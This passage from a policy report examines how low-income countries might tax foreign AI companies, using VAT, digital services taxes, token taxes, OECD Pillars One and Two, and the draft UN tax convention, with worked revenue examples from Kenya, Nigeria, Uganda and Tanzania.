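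Low-income countries almost certainly provide a very small part of AI companies' revenue. If about 5 percent of people use AI tools, as in many of these countries, a country of 20 million has a million users. If one in ten pays $100 a year, AI companies receive $10 million a year, which is $3 million in profit at a 30 percent margin. A country with full rights to tax that profit at 30 percent would collect $900,000 a year, or less than 5 cents per person. In the first section's example, the assumed AI profit in a country of this size was $100 million, about 33 times as much.

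If spending on AI grew enormously, to 5 percent of national income in a country at the top of the low-income group, AI companies would receive about $57 per person a year. At the same profit margin and tax rate, the government would collect about $5 per person if it could tax all of the profit, but under the permanent establishment rule it might still collect nothing.

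## Taxes a country can levy alone on foreign AI and digital firms

When a country cannot tax a foreign AI company's profit because the company has no office there, it can still tax what its residents pay for the service. Suppose 100,000 residents subscribe to a foreign chatbot at $20 a month, or $24 million a year in total. The government could charge VAT on the subscriptions, tax the company's local revenue, require business customers to withhold part of their payments as tax, or add a surcharge for using AI.

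A figure of 100,000 subscribers is optimistic for a low-income state, because a subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income even in the richest such states.

### Five ways to tax the same subscriptions

With VAT at 16 percent, Kenya's rate, the company adds $3.20 to each monthly bill and sends the tax office $3.84 million a year. The seller collects the tax because no tax office can collect it from 100,000 subscribers individually. The Kenya Revenue Authority lets foreign suppliers register through a simplified online system and sets no minimum level of sales. The tax office needs to know which customers live in the country and what they paid, and it relies mostly on the company for this information.

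VAT usually works differently for business customers. In Uganda, foreign suppliers charge VAT only to customers who are not registered for it, according to ALN (2026), an alliance of African law firms. A registered business accounts for the tax itself and can normally deduct it. If such businesses bought 40 percent of the subscriptions, the government would keep about $2.3 million instead of $3.84 million.

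A digital services tax takes a percentage of the company's revenue from the country's users, whatever its profit. At 3 percent, it raises $720,000. The tax office needs to know the company's local sales but not its costs, so the company can't reduce the tax by paying royalties to a sister company in a tax haven. The tax also brings in money while AI companies are still making losses. But it falls hardest on companies with low profit margins. A company that keeps 30 percent of its sales as profit loses a tenth of that profit to the tax, while one that keeps 3 percent loses all of it.

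A levy on deemed profit has a similar result because it taxes an assumed share of sales instead of measured profit. If the law treats 10 percent of sales as profit and taxes that at 30 percent, the company again owes 3 percent of its sales. Nigeria introduced a levy of 6 percent of turnover in 2022, according to TechCabal's *African countries are making digital service tax for foreign companies a norm*, which equals a 30 percent tax on an assumed margin of 20 percent. Because this kind of levy is a form of income tax, a tax treaty may forbid it, whereas governments often design digital services taxes to fall outside their treaties.

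A government can apply withholding tax to payments for digital services as well as to royalties. This works for a business, which files tax returns and has something to lose by ignoring the rule, but not for a student paying by phone. Uganda applies a 15 percent withholding tax when a local company buys digital services from a foreign affiliate, and a 5 percent digital services tax to other foreign suppliers. If businesses bought a fifth of the subscriptions in the example and withheld 15 percent, the government would receive $720,000. But a supplier can insist on receiving its full $20, and the business then pays $23.53 and bears the tax itself.

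A government could make banks and mobile-money companies withhold the tax from consumers' payments. These companies would have to identify which payments were for taxable services, but the record of a subscription bought through an app store may show only the store's name. In Kenya, only agents appointed by the tax authority, not ordinary customers, withhold VAT on digital services, according to the Kenya Revenue Authority's *Do consumers of digital services/over the top content withhold VAT*.

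The newest proposal is a token tax, a surcharge on billed AI use. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and many AI companies charge business users by the token. A 10 percent surcharge on the subscriptions would raise $2.4 million.

| Tax | Who pays the government | What the tax office must know | Who bears the cost | Yield on $24 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
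| VAT at 16% | AI company; registered businesses account for their own | Where customers live and what they pay | Mostly subscribers, if the company adds it to the bill | $3.84 million |
| Digital services tax at 3% | AI company | Sales to local users | The company, unless it raises prices | $0.72 million |
| 30% tax on a deemed margin of 10% | AI company | Sales to local users | The company, unless it raises prices | $0.72 million |
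| 15% withholding tax, with a fifth of sales to businesses | Business customer | Local firms' payments abroad | The customer, if the supplier insists on its full price | $0.72 million |
| Token tax at 10% | AI company | Billed use, or the number of tokens | Shared, depending on competition | $2.4 million |

These yields assume that everyone complies and nobody cancels. If the company's profit margin were 30 percent and the country had the right to tax all of that profit at 30 percent, it would collect $2.16 million, less than the VAT.

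### Who bears the cost

The VAT raises so much partly because the country's own residents may pay it. If each subscriber's bill rises from $20 to $23.20, the company still gets its $20 and residents pay the entire tax.

The tax takes money from the company only if it lowers the amount the company keeps from each payment. If the company leaves the bill at $20 with VAT included, it hands over $2.76 of each payment, and the government collects $3.31 million a year at the company's expense.

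Whether a company will do this depends on its costs and its rivals. Suppose it has no competitors and each extra subscriber costs it almost nothing. It has already chosen $20 because that price brings in the most money. If raising the bill to $23.20 would drive away 20,000 subscribers, total monthly payments would fall from $2 million to $1.86 million. The government takes the same share either way, so the company keeps more money by leaving the bill at $20 and absorbing the tax. But if competition has pushed the price close to the cost of chips and electricity, the company cannot absorb the 16 percent tax and has to charge more.

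Real companies are somewhere in between, and many set one price before tax and add VAT at the checkout. Even then, VAT has the advantage of taxing a foreign chatbot like local software. If the foreign product were exempt, it would have a 16 percent price advantage over one from a registered company in Nairobi.

### Kenya's two levies

Kenya's record of taxing foreign digital companies' sales is one of the best documented. It introduced a 1.5 percent digital service tax in January 2021. Revenue rose gradually but reached only $5 million in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 2024, the government replaced the tax with a "significant economic presence tax" on deemed profit, which PwC says has an effective rate of 3 percent.

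The new levy at first covered services sold over a "digital marketplace". EY's *Kenya enacts Finance Act, 2025* (2025) notes that this left companies unsure whether it applied to everything they did online. An AI company selling its own chatbot might have argued that it did not run a marketplace. From July 2025, Kenya extended the levy to any business carried out over the internet and ended an exemption for companies with annual sales below 5 million shillings, or about $39,000.

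In the year to June 2026, the old and new taxes together raised 1.61 billion shillings ($12 million), twice as much as the year before (Mahandara, *KRA revenue hits record Sh2.84 trillion as economy strengthens*). That was about 21 cents per Kenyan, and 0.06 percent of the 2.844 trillion shillings the tax authority collected. Income tax deducted from employees' pay raised about 370 times as much. The authority missed its target for the national treasury by 130 billion shillings, about 80 times what these taxes raised.

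Most of the growth in revenue since 2024 seems to come from the higher rate. At 3 percent, the roughly $333 million in sales that companies declared in 2024 would have yielded $10 million. A yield of $12 million implies declared sales of $400 million, so the wider law and a growing market may have added only about $2 million. The comparison is rough because some of the money was probably owed under the old tax.

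Kenya's experience also shows that companies without a local office pay some tax. By the end of August 2025, 454 foreign providers had paid 2.3 billion shillings, much of it under the original tax, according to Mwanaspoti's *KRA nets Sh2.3bn from tech giants without local units*. That is an average of about $39,000 each.

VAT on the same kind of service raises much more than the digital service tax. In the year to June 2023, Kenya collected 5.328 billion shillings from its digital service tax and VAT on digital sales combined, according to TechMoran's *Kenya Revenue Authority (KRA) collected Shs 5.328 Billion from the digital economy*. TechCabal's *Despite public outcry, Kenya has received billions* (2023) converts this to $37.5 million. The digital service tax was still growing and yielded only $5 million in 2024, so VAT must have supplied at least $32 million of the total, or more than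 85 percent. This is unsurprising, since the VAT rate was 16 percent and the digital service tax rate was 1.5 percent.

### Nigeria, Uganda and Tanzania

Nigeria collected about $21 million in VAT from foreign digital suppliers in 2023, $40–43 million in 2024 and an estimated $56–68 million in 2025, according to the African Tax Administration Forum's *Nigeria’s Digital Economy Tax Reforms Generate Over USD 120 Million* (2026). The forum advises African tax offices and helped Nigeria design the system. A Nigerian tax official attributes the revenue to rules that determine where a digital sale takes place and to a simplified procedure for foreign suppliers.

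Nigeria's VAT rate is 7.5 percent, so the 2025 estimate implies $750–910 million in taxed sales. A 3 percent levy on those sales would have raised $22–27 million. Even the VAT comes to only about a quarter of a dollar per Nigerian.

Zawya reported a much larger figure of 600 billion naira, or about $400 million, in September 2025. Collecting that much at a 7.5 percent tax rate would require more than $5 billion in foreign digital sales, so ATAF's later, lower figures are more believable.

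ATAF's results across the continent show an even wider gap between VAT and digital services taxes, at 40 to 1. In 2025, work that it supported brought in $142.96 million through better compliance with VAT on cross-border sales and $3.57 million in digital services tax, according to Christopher's *ATAF Records $907.8m in Tax Assessments in 2025*. These figures cover only ATAF's projects, not the two taxes' total revenue, and fewer countries have a digital services tax.

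Uganda is the only one of these four countries in the low-income group. It has charged 18 percent VAT on foreign electronic services since July 2021 and a 5 percent digital services tax since July 2023. The VAT would raise $4.32 million on the example's $24 million in sales, and the digital services tax would raise $1.2 million. But the tax authority was still sending notices to selected foreign providers in early 2026 to get them to comply, ALN reports.

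Tanzania has kept adding taxes on foreign digital suppliers. They have had to file every month and pay 18 percent VAT and a 2 percent digital services tax, according to the Tanzania Revenue Authority's *Introduction of Income Tax and VAT on Electronic Services*. PwC reports an increase in the digital services tax to 3 percent. Since July 1, 2026, some foreign digital services have also been subject to excise duty, according to KPMG's *Tanzania* (2026).

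Tanzania collected $71.5 million from 1,820 online businesses in the nine months to March 2025, which looks far better than Kenya's revenue. Most of that money came from betting, according to *Tanzania Nets $71.5M in Digital Taxes in Just Nine Months* (Njoya, 2025). The total is therefore a poor guide to what Tanzania could collect from a foreign AI company.

Results may differ in other African countries because their rules differ. ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, finds that African governments design and run VAT on foreign digital suppliers in widely different ways.

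### Counting tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes token taxes partly to share AI revenue with countries that have no AI companies. An AI company can move its profit or its data centers to a low-tax country, but it would owe a token tax wherever its customers are. If the rate were 10 percent and a user in Malawi were billed $1, the company would owe Malawi 10 cents. The tax would apply only to companies above some level of revenue, and only to their sales to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else.

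They worry that companies would understate how many tokens their customers use. An AI company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Many models also generate hidden tokens while reasoning, which an outside auditor cannot see. The proposal therefore gives the job of checking to the cloud provider, the company whose data centers run the model, in three stages:

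1. In a "black-box" audit, the cloud provider checks the reported number of tokens against its own records, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway taxes oil companies in a similar way, using standard values in place of the ones companies report.
3. If that fails too, the AI company must show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

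Nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that token taxes would currently need the third, which AI companies are likely to resist because it exposes trade secrets. In comparing possible taxes, they still rate the token tax high for ease of auditing, but that rating seems to reflect their hopes for future research more than current methods.

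Companies could also avoid the tax by running an open model on their own computers, since they would then receive no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced AI chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Neither would be easy to set up, and a low-income state could do little to bring either about.

A low-income state would also struggle to enforce the rest of the plan. Malawi has no authority over a cloud provider in Virginia, so it cannot make the provider keep records or audit its customers. It could threaten to block payments to companies that refuse to cooperate, but blocking them would mainly hurt Malawian users. A large market such as the European Union has a better chance of making companies comply.

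The tax office may not need to count tokens anyway. If the tax is 10 percent of the bill, it needs to know only the size of the bill, as with VAT. A chatbot subscription has a flat price, so the number of tokens used doesn't affect the $2.4 million in the example. The government could collect the same sum by raising VAT on AI subscriptions from 16 to 26 percent.

If a government charges a fixed sum for each token, the tax depends on how many tokens a model produces. Irwin and colleagues argue that such a tax is steadier than one on computation, because a more efficient model does less computation but produces as many tokens. However, their own example of the tax is a percentage of the price. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, a 10 percent tax falls from $1 to 10 cents. A fixed charge would avoid this, but it would tax speakers of some languages more than others. If a sentence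 takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, a Chichewa speaker would pay twice as much tax. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different languages.

Any special tax on AI also needs a definition of AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that AI is hard to separate from the products around it, such as a search engine whose results later help train a model. A small tax office can avoid having to define AI by charging the same VAT on all imported digital services.

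Even a token tax that works might discourage people from using AI. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could drive away users who can barely afford AI, and suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits become very large. A low-income state, where few people use AI and many of them could not pay much more, could lose more from the drop in use than it gains from the tax.

### Consumption taxes when AI replaces workers

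Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, make a broader case for taxing consumption. They consider an economy in which AI does more and more of the work, so that wages become a smaller part of total income. In their model, the most that a government can raise by taxing wages is:

maximum wage-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income, and less than 10 percent of output when capital receives 90 percent.

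A consumption tax keeps raising revenue because people who live off investments also spend money. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to taxing wages and taking a one-time share of existing wealth. A 16 percent tax on spending corresponds to taking 13.8 percent of each (0.16 ÷ 1.16). The tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

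One paper counts token taxes and digital services taxes as consumption taxes, provided that governments apply them only to final consumers, and recommends collecting them through existing VAT systems. Taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage them from using it even where it makes production cheaper. Kenya's levy, however, applies to sales to businesses as well as consumers.

The advice to strengthen VAT suits low-income states in that they already rely heavily on consumption taxes, but the model behind it has no foreign owners. In a closed economy, AI shareholders pay consumption tax when they spend their profits. An American shareholder who profits from Ugandan subscriptions will probably spend the money in the United States and pay no Ugandan VAT. Uganda's consumption tax therefore falls mainly on Ugandans, unless foreign companies absorb some of it by charging less.

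Korinek and Lockwood also expect evasion and administrative costs to limit how high consumption taxes can go. In a more extreme future, where AI systems use most of the economy's output for their own purposes, human spending would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, from September 2026, is more skeptical of token taxes. It compares ways to reduce inequality, including taxes on capital, consumption, energy and AI use, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone. The token tax reduces inequality the least in the long run. At first it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because even fewer people own AI than own other capital. But as AI software becomes abundant, the paper expects most income to go to whatever remains scarce, such as computer chips, robots or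 work that only people can do.

Suppose a country has output of $20 billion and spends 5 percent of it on AI. A 10 percent token tax raises $100 million, or 0.5 percent of output. If output later triples to $60 billion while falling prices hold AI spending to $1.2 billion, the tax raises $120 million, or only 0.2 percent of output.

This forecast depends on AI software becoming cheap. If a few companies keep prices high, the base of a token tax would shrink less. The paper's ranking also concerns inequality within a country, whereas a low-income state may want the tax mainly to bring in money from abroad. Still, a shrinking tax base would be a problem for any government. The paper's highest-ranked alternatives, such as taxing computing hardware or giving every citizen a stake in capital, need assets that are mostly in other countries.

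### American retaliation

The United States, where most of the big digital companies are based, regards digital services taxes as discrimination against these companies. In December 2019, it threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine, over France's 3 percent tax. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries with such taxes.

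Several governments have since given up their taxes:

- India abolished a 6 percent levy on online advertising from April 1, 2025, during trade talks with the United States. It had already ended a 2 percent levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024.
- New Zealand dropped plans for a 3 percent digital services tax in May 2025.
- Canada announced on June 29, 2025 that it would withdraw its 3 percent tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and one day before the first payments were due.
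- Pakistan suspended a 5 percent tax on foreign online sellers at the end of July 2025, as it was completing a trade deal with the United States.

Canada is the clearest case of a country yielding to a threat. The other governments may have had additional reasons, and New Zealand's tax had never taken effect. Human Rights Watch says Kenya also faced "stiff US pressure", but Kenya was still collecting its levy in 2026.

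The threatened tariffs can easily outweigh the revenue from the tax. If a country exports $600 million of goods a year to the United States, an extra 2 percent tariff adds $12 million in duties, as much as Kenya's levies raised in the year to June 2026. A clothing exporter could lose its American customers because of a tax that adds almost nothing to the national budget.

VAT carries less risk because it applies to local and foreign sellers alike. American officials have also complained about VAT, but India, New Zealand, Canada and Pakistan kept their versions of it when they gave up the narrower taxes.

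Countries might also resist better as a group. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition could introduce token taxes together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU could do so because companies want access to its market, but low-income states have much less to offer, even together. Many of them are instead negotiating for a common rule at the United Nations.

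## International agreements on who may tax digital profits

In October 2021, 137 governments agreed to a two-part tax deal in negotiations run by the OECD. Pillar One would move some of the taxable profit of the world's largest companies to the countries where their customers are, even if the companies have no office there. Five years later, it has not taken effect. Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15 percent. African governments wanted more than either pillar offered them, and have since started talks on a separate treaty at the United Nations.

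### Pillar One

Pillar One covers corporate groups with sales above €20 billion a year and profits above 10 percent of sales, apart from mining, oil and regulated financial companies. The profit it would move, which negotiators call Amount A, is:

moved profit = 25% × (profit − 10% × sales)

Each country would apply its own tax rate to a share of this profit equal to its share of the group's sales.

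Suppose an AI company has worldwide sales of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion. The first €10 billion of profit is taxed where it is now. A quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion, becomes taxable in the customers' countries, in proportion to sales. If people in a low-income state buy €10 million of the company's services, or 0.01 percent of its sales, the state can tax €500,000 of profit. At a rate of 30 percent it collects €150,000, which is less than one cent per person in a country of 20 million.

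A country qualifies only if the company sells at least €1 million there, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion. Most low-income states would face the lower threshold, which a company would reach with 2,500 subscribers paying €100 a year. But an AI company that is still making losses would owe these states nothing, however many subscribers it had.

Countries that want a share of the profit also have to give up their digital services taxes. In the example, a 3 percent tax on sales would raise €300,000, twice as much as Pillar One. The two would raise the same amount only if the company's profit were 50 percent of its sales.

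Pillar One has the advantage of covering drug makers, car companies and other businesses that a digital services tax leaves out. *A Toss Up?* (Starkov and Jin, 2024) compares the two approaches for African governments, whose tax organizations helped commission the study. It identifies 100 groups that Pillar One would have covered in 2022, with €165 billion of profit to reallocate. Technology companies account for 47 percent of that profit, and American groups for 63 percent.

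| Tax | 38 African countries | 15 West African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | €684 million | €232 million |
| 3% digital services tax, purely digital companies | €559 million | €183 million |
| 3% digital services tax, wider group of companies | €1.2 billion | €558 million |
| 5% digital services tax, purely digital companies | €931 million | €305 million |
| 5% digital services tax, wider group of companies | €2 billion | €930 million |

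The 38 countries have roughly a billion people, so Pillar One would raise about 65 cents per person. The amount would be lower in the poorest states, because the average includes South Africa and Egypt. But Pillar One does relatively well in the poorer markets. In Burundi, Cameroon, Chad and Gabon together, it would raise about as much as a 5 percent tax on purely digital companies, probably because people there buy few digital services.

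These figures are rough because Starkov and Jin had no access to tax returns and partly had to estimate where each company makes its sales. They also assume that every country takes part. If American groups stayed out, and made up the same share of the total in Africa as they do worldwide, Pillar One's €684 million would fall to about €250 million.

Pillar One cannot take effect without the United States. Its treaty needs ratification by at least 30 countries that are together home to at least 60 percent of the affected groups, and half of the 100 groups in the study are American. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. *Thematic briefing Cross border services UN FCITC* (2025) calls ratification "extremely unlikely".

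Some developing countries had objected to Pillar One long before that. Kenya and Nigeria were among the four members of the OECD-led talks that did not join the 2021 agreement. South Centre's *OECD Two Pillar Solution Designed to Prevent the Offshoring* (2026) argues that Pillar One was meant to minimize the profits taxable in customers' countries. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, cannot easily prove what the negotiators intended, but the formula is modest. In the example, five-sixths of the AI company's profit stays where existing rules put it.

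### The 15 percent minimum tax

Pillar Two applies to groups with sales of at least €750 million and has taken effect in many countries. If a group pays less than 15 percent tax on its profit in a country, that country or another can collect the difference as a top-up tax.

Suppose a French group owns a factory in a low-income state. The factory makes a profit of $10 million but, because of a partial tax holiday, pays only $500,000 in tax, or 5 percent. At the 15 percent minimum rate it would owe $1.5 million, so the top-up is $1 million. (The actual rules first exempt a small return on payroll and equipment.) The low-income state can claim the $1 million by passing a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, France can collect the money under a rule for parent companies. If France has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

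A low-income state that keeps its tax holidays and does nothing else therefore loses the revenue to a richer government. Bloomberg Law's *Global Tax Redo Leaves Africa Still Vulnerable to Revenue Loss* (2026) reports that the African Tax Administration Forum has warned its members that other governments will take this revenue unless members act.

A government that passes a domestic top-up tax needs auditors who can apply very complicated rules, and it may have signed a contract promising not to raise an investor's taxes. Picciotto, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *The GloBE Rules*, also question the OECD's claim that this tax will help developing countries collect the full 15 percent.

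According to the Windfall Trust, the OECD estimates that the minimum tax would raise $155–190 billion a year worldwide. Poor countries are likely to receive much less of this than rich ones because they host few large multinationals. South Centre's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Corporate Tax Rate for African Economies* (2022) uses data on 28 African economies from 2000 to 2020 to test whether an effective corporate tax rate of at least 15 percent is associated with higher revenue. It finds a positive effect that is not statistically significant. The data predate the minimum tax, so this is only an indirect test of its effect.

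The minimum tax raises almost no revenue for low-income states from foreign AI services. A company that serves Malawi from California reports no profit in Malawi, so Malawi has no profit on which to charge a top-up tax. The minimum tax would matter more if the company built a data center in Malawi and asked for a tax holiday.

### The exemption for American companies

American groups no longer face most of the minimum tax. The G7, seven large rich economies, agreed to exempt them in June 2025, and the 147 members of the OECD-led talks accepted this on January 5, 2026. Under the new "side-by-side" arrangement, other countries cannot collect top-up tax from an American group through the rule for parent companies or the backup rule. Only American companies qualify so far, according to DLA Piper (2026).

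The argument for the exemption is that American law already taxes US companies' domestic and foreign profits heavily enough, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) says the agreement brings stability and protects the right of all countries, "particularly developing countries", to tax local income first. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, so the low-income state in the example could still collect its $1 million if the factory had an American parent.

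If the state did not collect the tax, however, neither France nor any other country could collect it under these rules. The American company would keep the money, except for any US tax it owed. Wolters Kluwer's *The SbS Package and the Irony of Global Tax Cooperation* argues that this gives developing countries a strong incentive to forgo a domestic top-up tax. Before the exemption, a tax holiday for an American investor mostly gave revenue to another government. Now it can save the investor money again, so countries have a reason to compete by offering one.

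ATAF (2026) welcomes the continued priority for domestic top-up taxes but worries about the package's more generous treatment of some tax incentives. Investors have more reason to ask for an incentive if it no longer triggers a top-up. Tax campaigners object to the whole arrangement. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running record of the UN talks, criticizes governments for making the deal behind closed doors at the OECD while negotiating openly at the UN.

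### The UN tax convention

The African Group, a bloc of 54 states, began the UN process in 2022 with a resolution calling for "inclusive and effective" tax cooperation. Nigeria led the effort. Supporters of the UN process argue that the OECD has written rules that suit its mostly rich members. The OECD replies that 147 countries and territories take part in its tax talks. But countries can take part in talks that others designed without setting the agenda, and developing countries have a large majority at the UN.

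When governments approved the terms of the UN talks in 2024, eight voted against them: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States walked out in February 2025 and has said it will reject the outcome. Bajpai reports that it objects to the move away from consensus, which would have let a single country block a decision.

The other governments are negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. They published the first full drafts in July 2026 and a revised convention on November 16. The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on November 30 and is due to end on December 10. Three more rounds will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the UN General Assembly that September.

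Article 5 of the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (January 2026) would give a country a right to tax if companies have markets, earn revenue, create value or carry out economic activity there. This would be a large change from the permanent establishment rule, but the article is a general principle and does not set a share or a rate.

The Tax Justice Network estimates that Article 5 would let countries collect an extra $500 billion a year from multinationals without raising tax rates. The estimate depends on countries starting to tax multinationals according to where their real economic activity takes place, and a government could sign the convention and still argue for years about how to do that. The $500 billion is also a world total, and Malawi's share would be small because little economic activity takes place there.

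The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, said in a February 2026 report that one UN tax proposal would harm developing countries. José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, called the analysis flawed, and the Tax Justice Network called it "shameless". Still, sellers might pass some of the cost on to local customers, as with national digital taxes.

The hardest dispute is over the roughly 3,000 existing tax treaties, most of which contain the permanent establishment rule. The July draft of the convention would keep these treaties in force but let a country that wanted to change one oblige its partner to negotiate "in good faith and without undue delay" (EY, *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026), although the partner could still refuse the change.

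*The UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation Protocols* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, calls for the services protocol to override conflicting treaties automatically, or at least for a fast way to change them all together. By contrast, at the end of the first week in Nairobi, Ireland said on behalf of all 27 European Union members that the protocols should be optional and that only countries that explicitly agree should have to change their existing commitments.

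The two sides also disagree about the OECD's existing work. Norway, the United Kingdom and Germany said that an older agreement already covers much of what the convention says about helping other tax offices. Kenya replied that existing standards should adapt to the UN convention, not the other way around. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, finds that the November draft includes some of what governments asked for but leaves several of the most important questions open.

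### What the services protocol would let a country tax

The draft services protocol covers general fees for services, insurance premiums and payments for "automated digital services". These are services that a company supplies over the internet with minimal human involvement, such as online advertising and cloud computing. An AI chatbot would almost certainly qualify, although the list of examples does not name it.

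A country could tax these services if the consumers or other users live there, or if the company collects user data there. The company would not need an office there. The country could take a percentage of the company's local sales, up to a maximum rate that the draft leaves blank. The company could instead choose to pay the country's normal tax rate on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit.

The protocol takes much of this from Article 12B of the UN model tax treaty, which governments can copy when they negotiate with one another. A commentary on Article 12B suggests taxing 3 or 4 percent of sales. For companies that choose to pay on profit instead, the formula is:

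tax = local sales × company's profit margin × 30% × local tax rate

For the AI company in the earlier example, this comes to €10 million × 30% × 30% × 30%, or €270,000. The protocol drops the fixed 30 percent share. If "reasonable allocation" meant dividing all of the company's profit in proportion to sales, the country could tax €3 million and collect €900,000. But a company would surely propose a smaller share.

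| Method | AI company with a 30% profit margin | AI company making a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | €150,000 | Nothing |
| Article 12B, on profit | €270,000 | Nothing |
| Article 12B, 3% of sales | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Article 12B, 4% of sales | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Protocol, on all profit divided by sales | €900,000 | Nothing |

The company's right to choose could cost poor countries a lot of revenue. A company that is losing money would choose the tax on profit and pay nothing, even if it had millions of paying users. A profitable company would choose whichever method was cheaper. Latif (2026), in *Submission Related to Workstream 1*, proposes a maximum of 5 percent of sales for automated digital services. That maximum would raise €500,000 in the example, but only if the company could not lower its bill by choosing the tax on profit.

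ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention Draft Protocol on Cross-Border Services* identifies two further weaknesses in the protocol. Article 12B uses the profit margin of the whole multinational group, while the protocol uses only that of the company providing the service, so a group could sell through a subsidiary that passes nearly all its profit to a sister company. A company might also be able to place a few employees in a country and owe tax there only on the income those employees earn for it.

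Nobody can reliably estimate the protocol's revenue while the rates are blank. The closest evidence is *A Tough Call?* (Starkov and Jin, 2022), which compared Article 12B with Pillar One for African countries and the South Centre's members. Article 12B might not raise enough to be the better option if it applied only to purely digital companies, at 3 percent of sales and with a free choice of method. It could raise enough if it covered more companies, set a higher rate or limited the choice of method. The rates and definitions now under negotiation therefore matter at least as much as whether the rules come from the UN or the OECD.

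### If the United States stays out

A low-income state usually does not need a new treaty to tax American AI companies. ICTD calculates that tax treaties cover 81 percent of the world's services imports but only 11 percent of low-income countries' services imports. Where no treaty applies, the main difficulty is getting the company to pay, as in Kenya.

Joining the protocol could even reduce such a state's revenue. The draft covers digital services taxes as well as income taxes, so it would cap tax rates that now have no limit. If governments settled on a maximum of 3 percent, Uganda would have to lower its 5 percent digital services tax for companies from the other member countries.

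In exchange, those companies could deduct the tax from what they owe at home. For example, if a company based in a member country paid Uganda €300,000 and owed €2 million at home on the same income, it would pay its home government only €1.7 million. Its total tax would still be €2 million, so it would have no reason to raise its prices in Uganda. Most countries that are large exporters of services do not give this credit for remote services unless a treaty requires it, so the credit could be a real benefit.

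The benefit disappears if the home country is the United States. An American company would pay Uganda's tax on top of its American tax and might pass the cost on to Ugandan customers. The US government would have no new duty to share information about the company's sales or help collect unpaid tax. It might also retaliate, as it has against national digital taxes. On the other hand, the protocol's cap would not protect the company, because the draft covers only residents of member countries.

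The protocol could cover some American groups indirectly. If a group sold to Ugandans through an Irish subsidiary and Ireland joined, the protocol would cover the subsidiary. But the group could move those sales to an American company, and Ireland has asked for the protocols to be optional. The protocol would also cover Chinese AI companies if China joined.

A convention without the United States could therefore help poor countries tax European companies and use similar rules, which would be easier for a small tax office to run. It would do much less to bring them a share of American AI profits.

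### A progressive global corporate tax

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests a more ambitious use of the OECD's two pillars, taxing the largest and most profitable companies at higher rates than other businesses. Pillar One would move 30 to 50 percent, rather than 25 percent, of profits above the 10 percent margin. The minimum tax would rise from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. The Trust roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year.

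The aim is to tax economic rent, so that if a few AI companies came to earn a large share of the world's income, governments could take more of their profit without raising taxes on ordinary firms. An international minimum rate would also give the companies less reason to move their profit to low-tax countries. The Trust acknowledges that companies might split into smaller ones to avoid the higher rates.

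The two changes would have very different effects on a low-income state. If half of the excess profit were moved, the state in the earlier example could tax €1 million of profit and collect €300,000, the same as from a 3 percent digital services tax. At the same profit margin and tax rate, a country at the top of the low-income group would collect about $1.70 per person a year if AI took 5 percent of its national income. It would collect more if AI companies' margins rose well above 30 percent.

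A higher minimum tax would bring such a state very little. The AI company with €30 billion in profit might pay up to €3 billion more, but the money would go first to the countries where the company reports its profit and then to its parent company's country. Most of the $400 billion would probably go to fairly rich governments, unless they agreed to share it.

The proposal also needs American support, and the record so far is poor. Pillar One has stalled at 25 percent, and American multinational groups are exempt from most of the 15 percent minimum. The Windfall Trust acknowledges that tax experts will be deeply skeptical. It describes the plan as a long-term strategy and argues that a crisis can make radical ideas acceptable, as it did when governments created the Bretton Woods financial system at the end of the Second World War.

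Bretton Woods is an awkward precedent because the United States led its design and expected to benefit from it. Transformative AI might give the American government a reason to want a higher minimum tax, since it would need to replace lost taxes on wages and could collect much of the new revenue itself. It would have no such reason to support a larger Pillar One, which would move taxable profit from the United States to the countries where AI companies have customers.

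## Proposals to share AI wealth across borders

A low-income state that taxes AI services can collect revenue only on what its residents buy, which is very little. Several proposals avoid this limit by having AI companies or their home governments share profits earned worldwide. A village where no one uses AI could then receive as much as a city where many people do.

The sums have to be large to make much difference. Paying $1 a day to 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, would cost $292 billion a year. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

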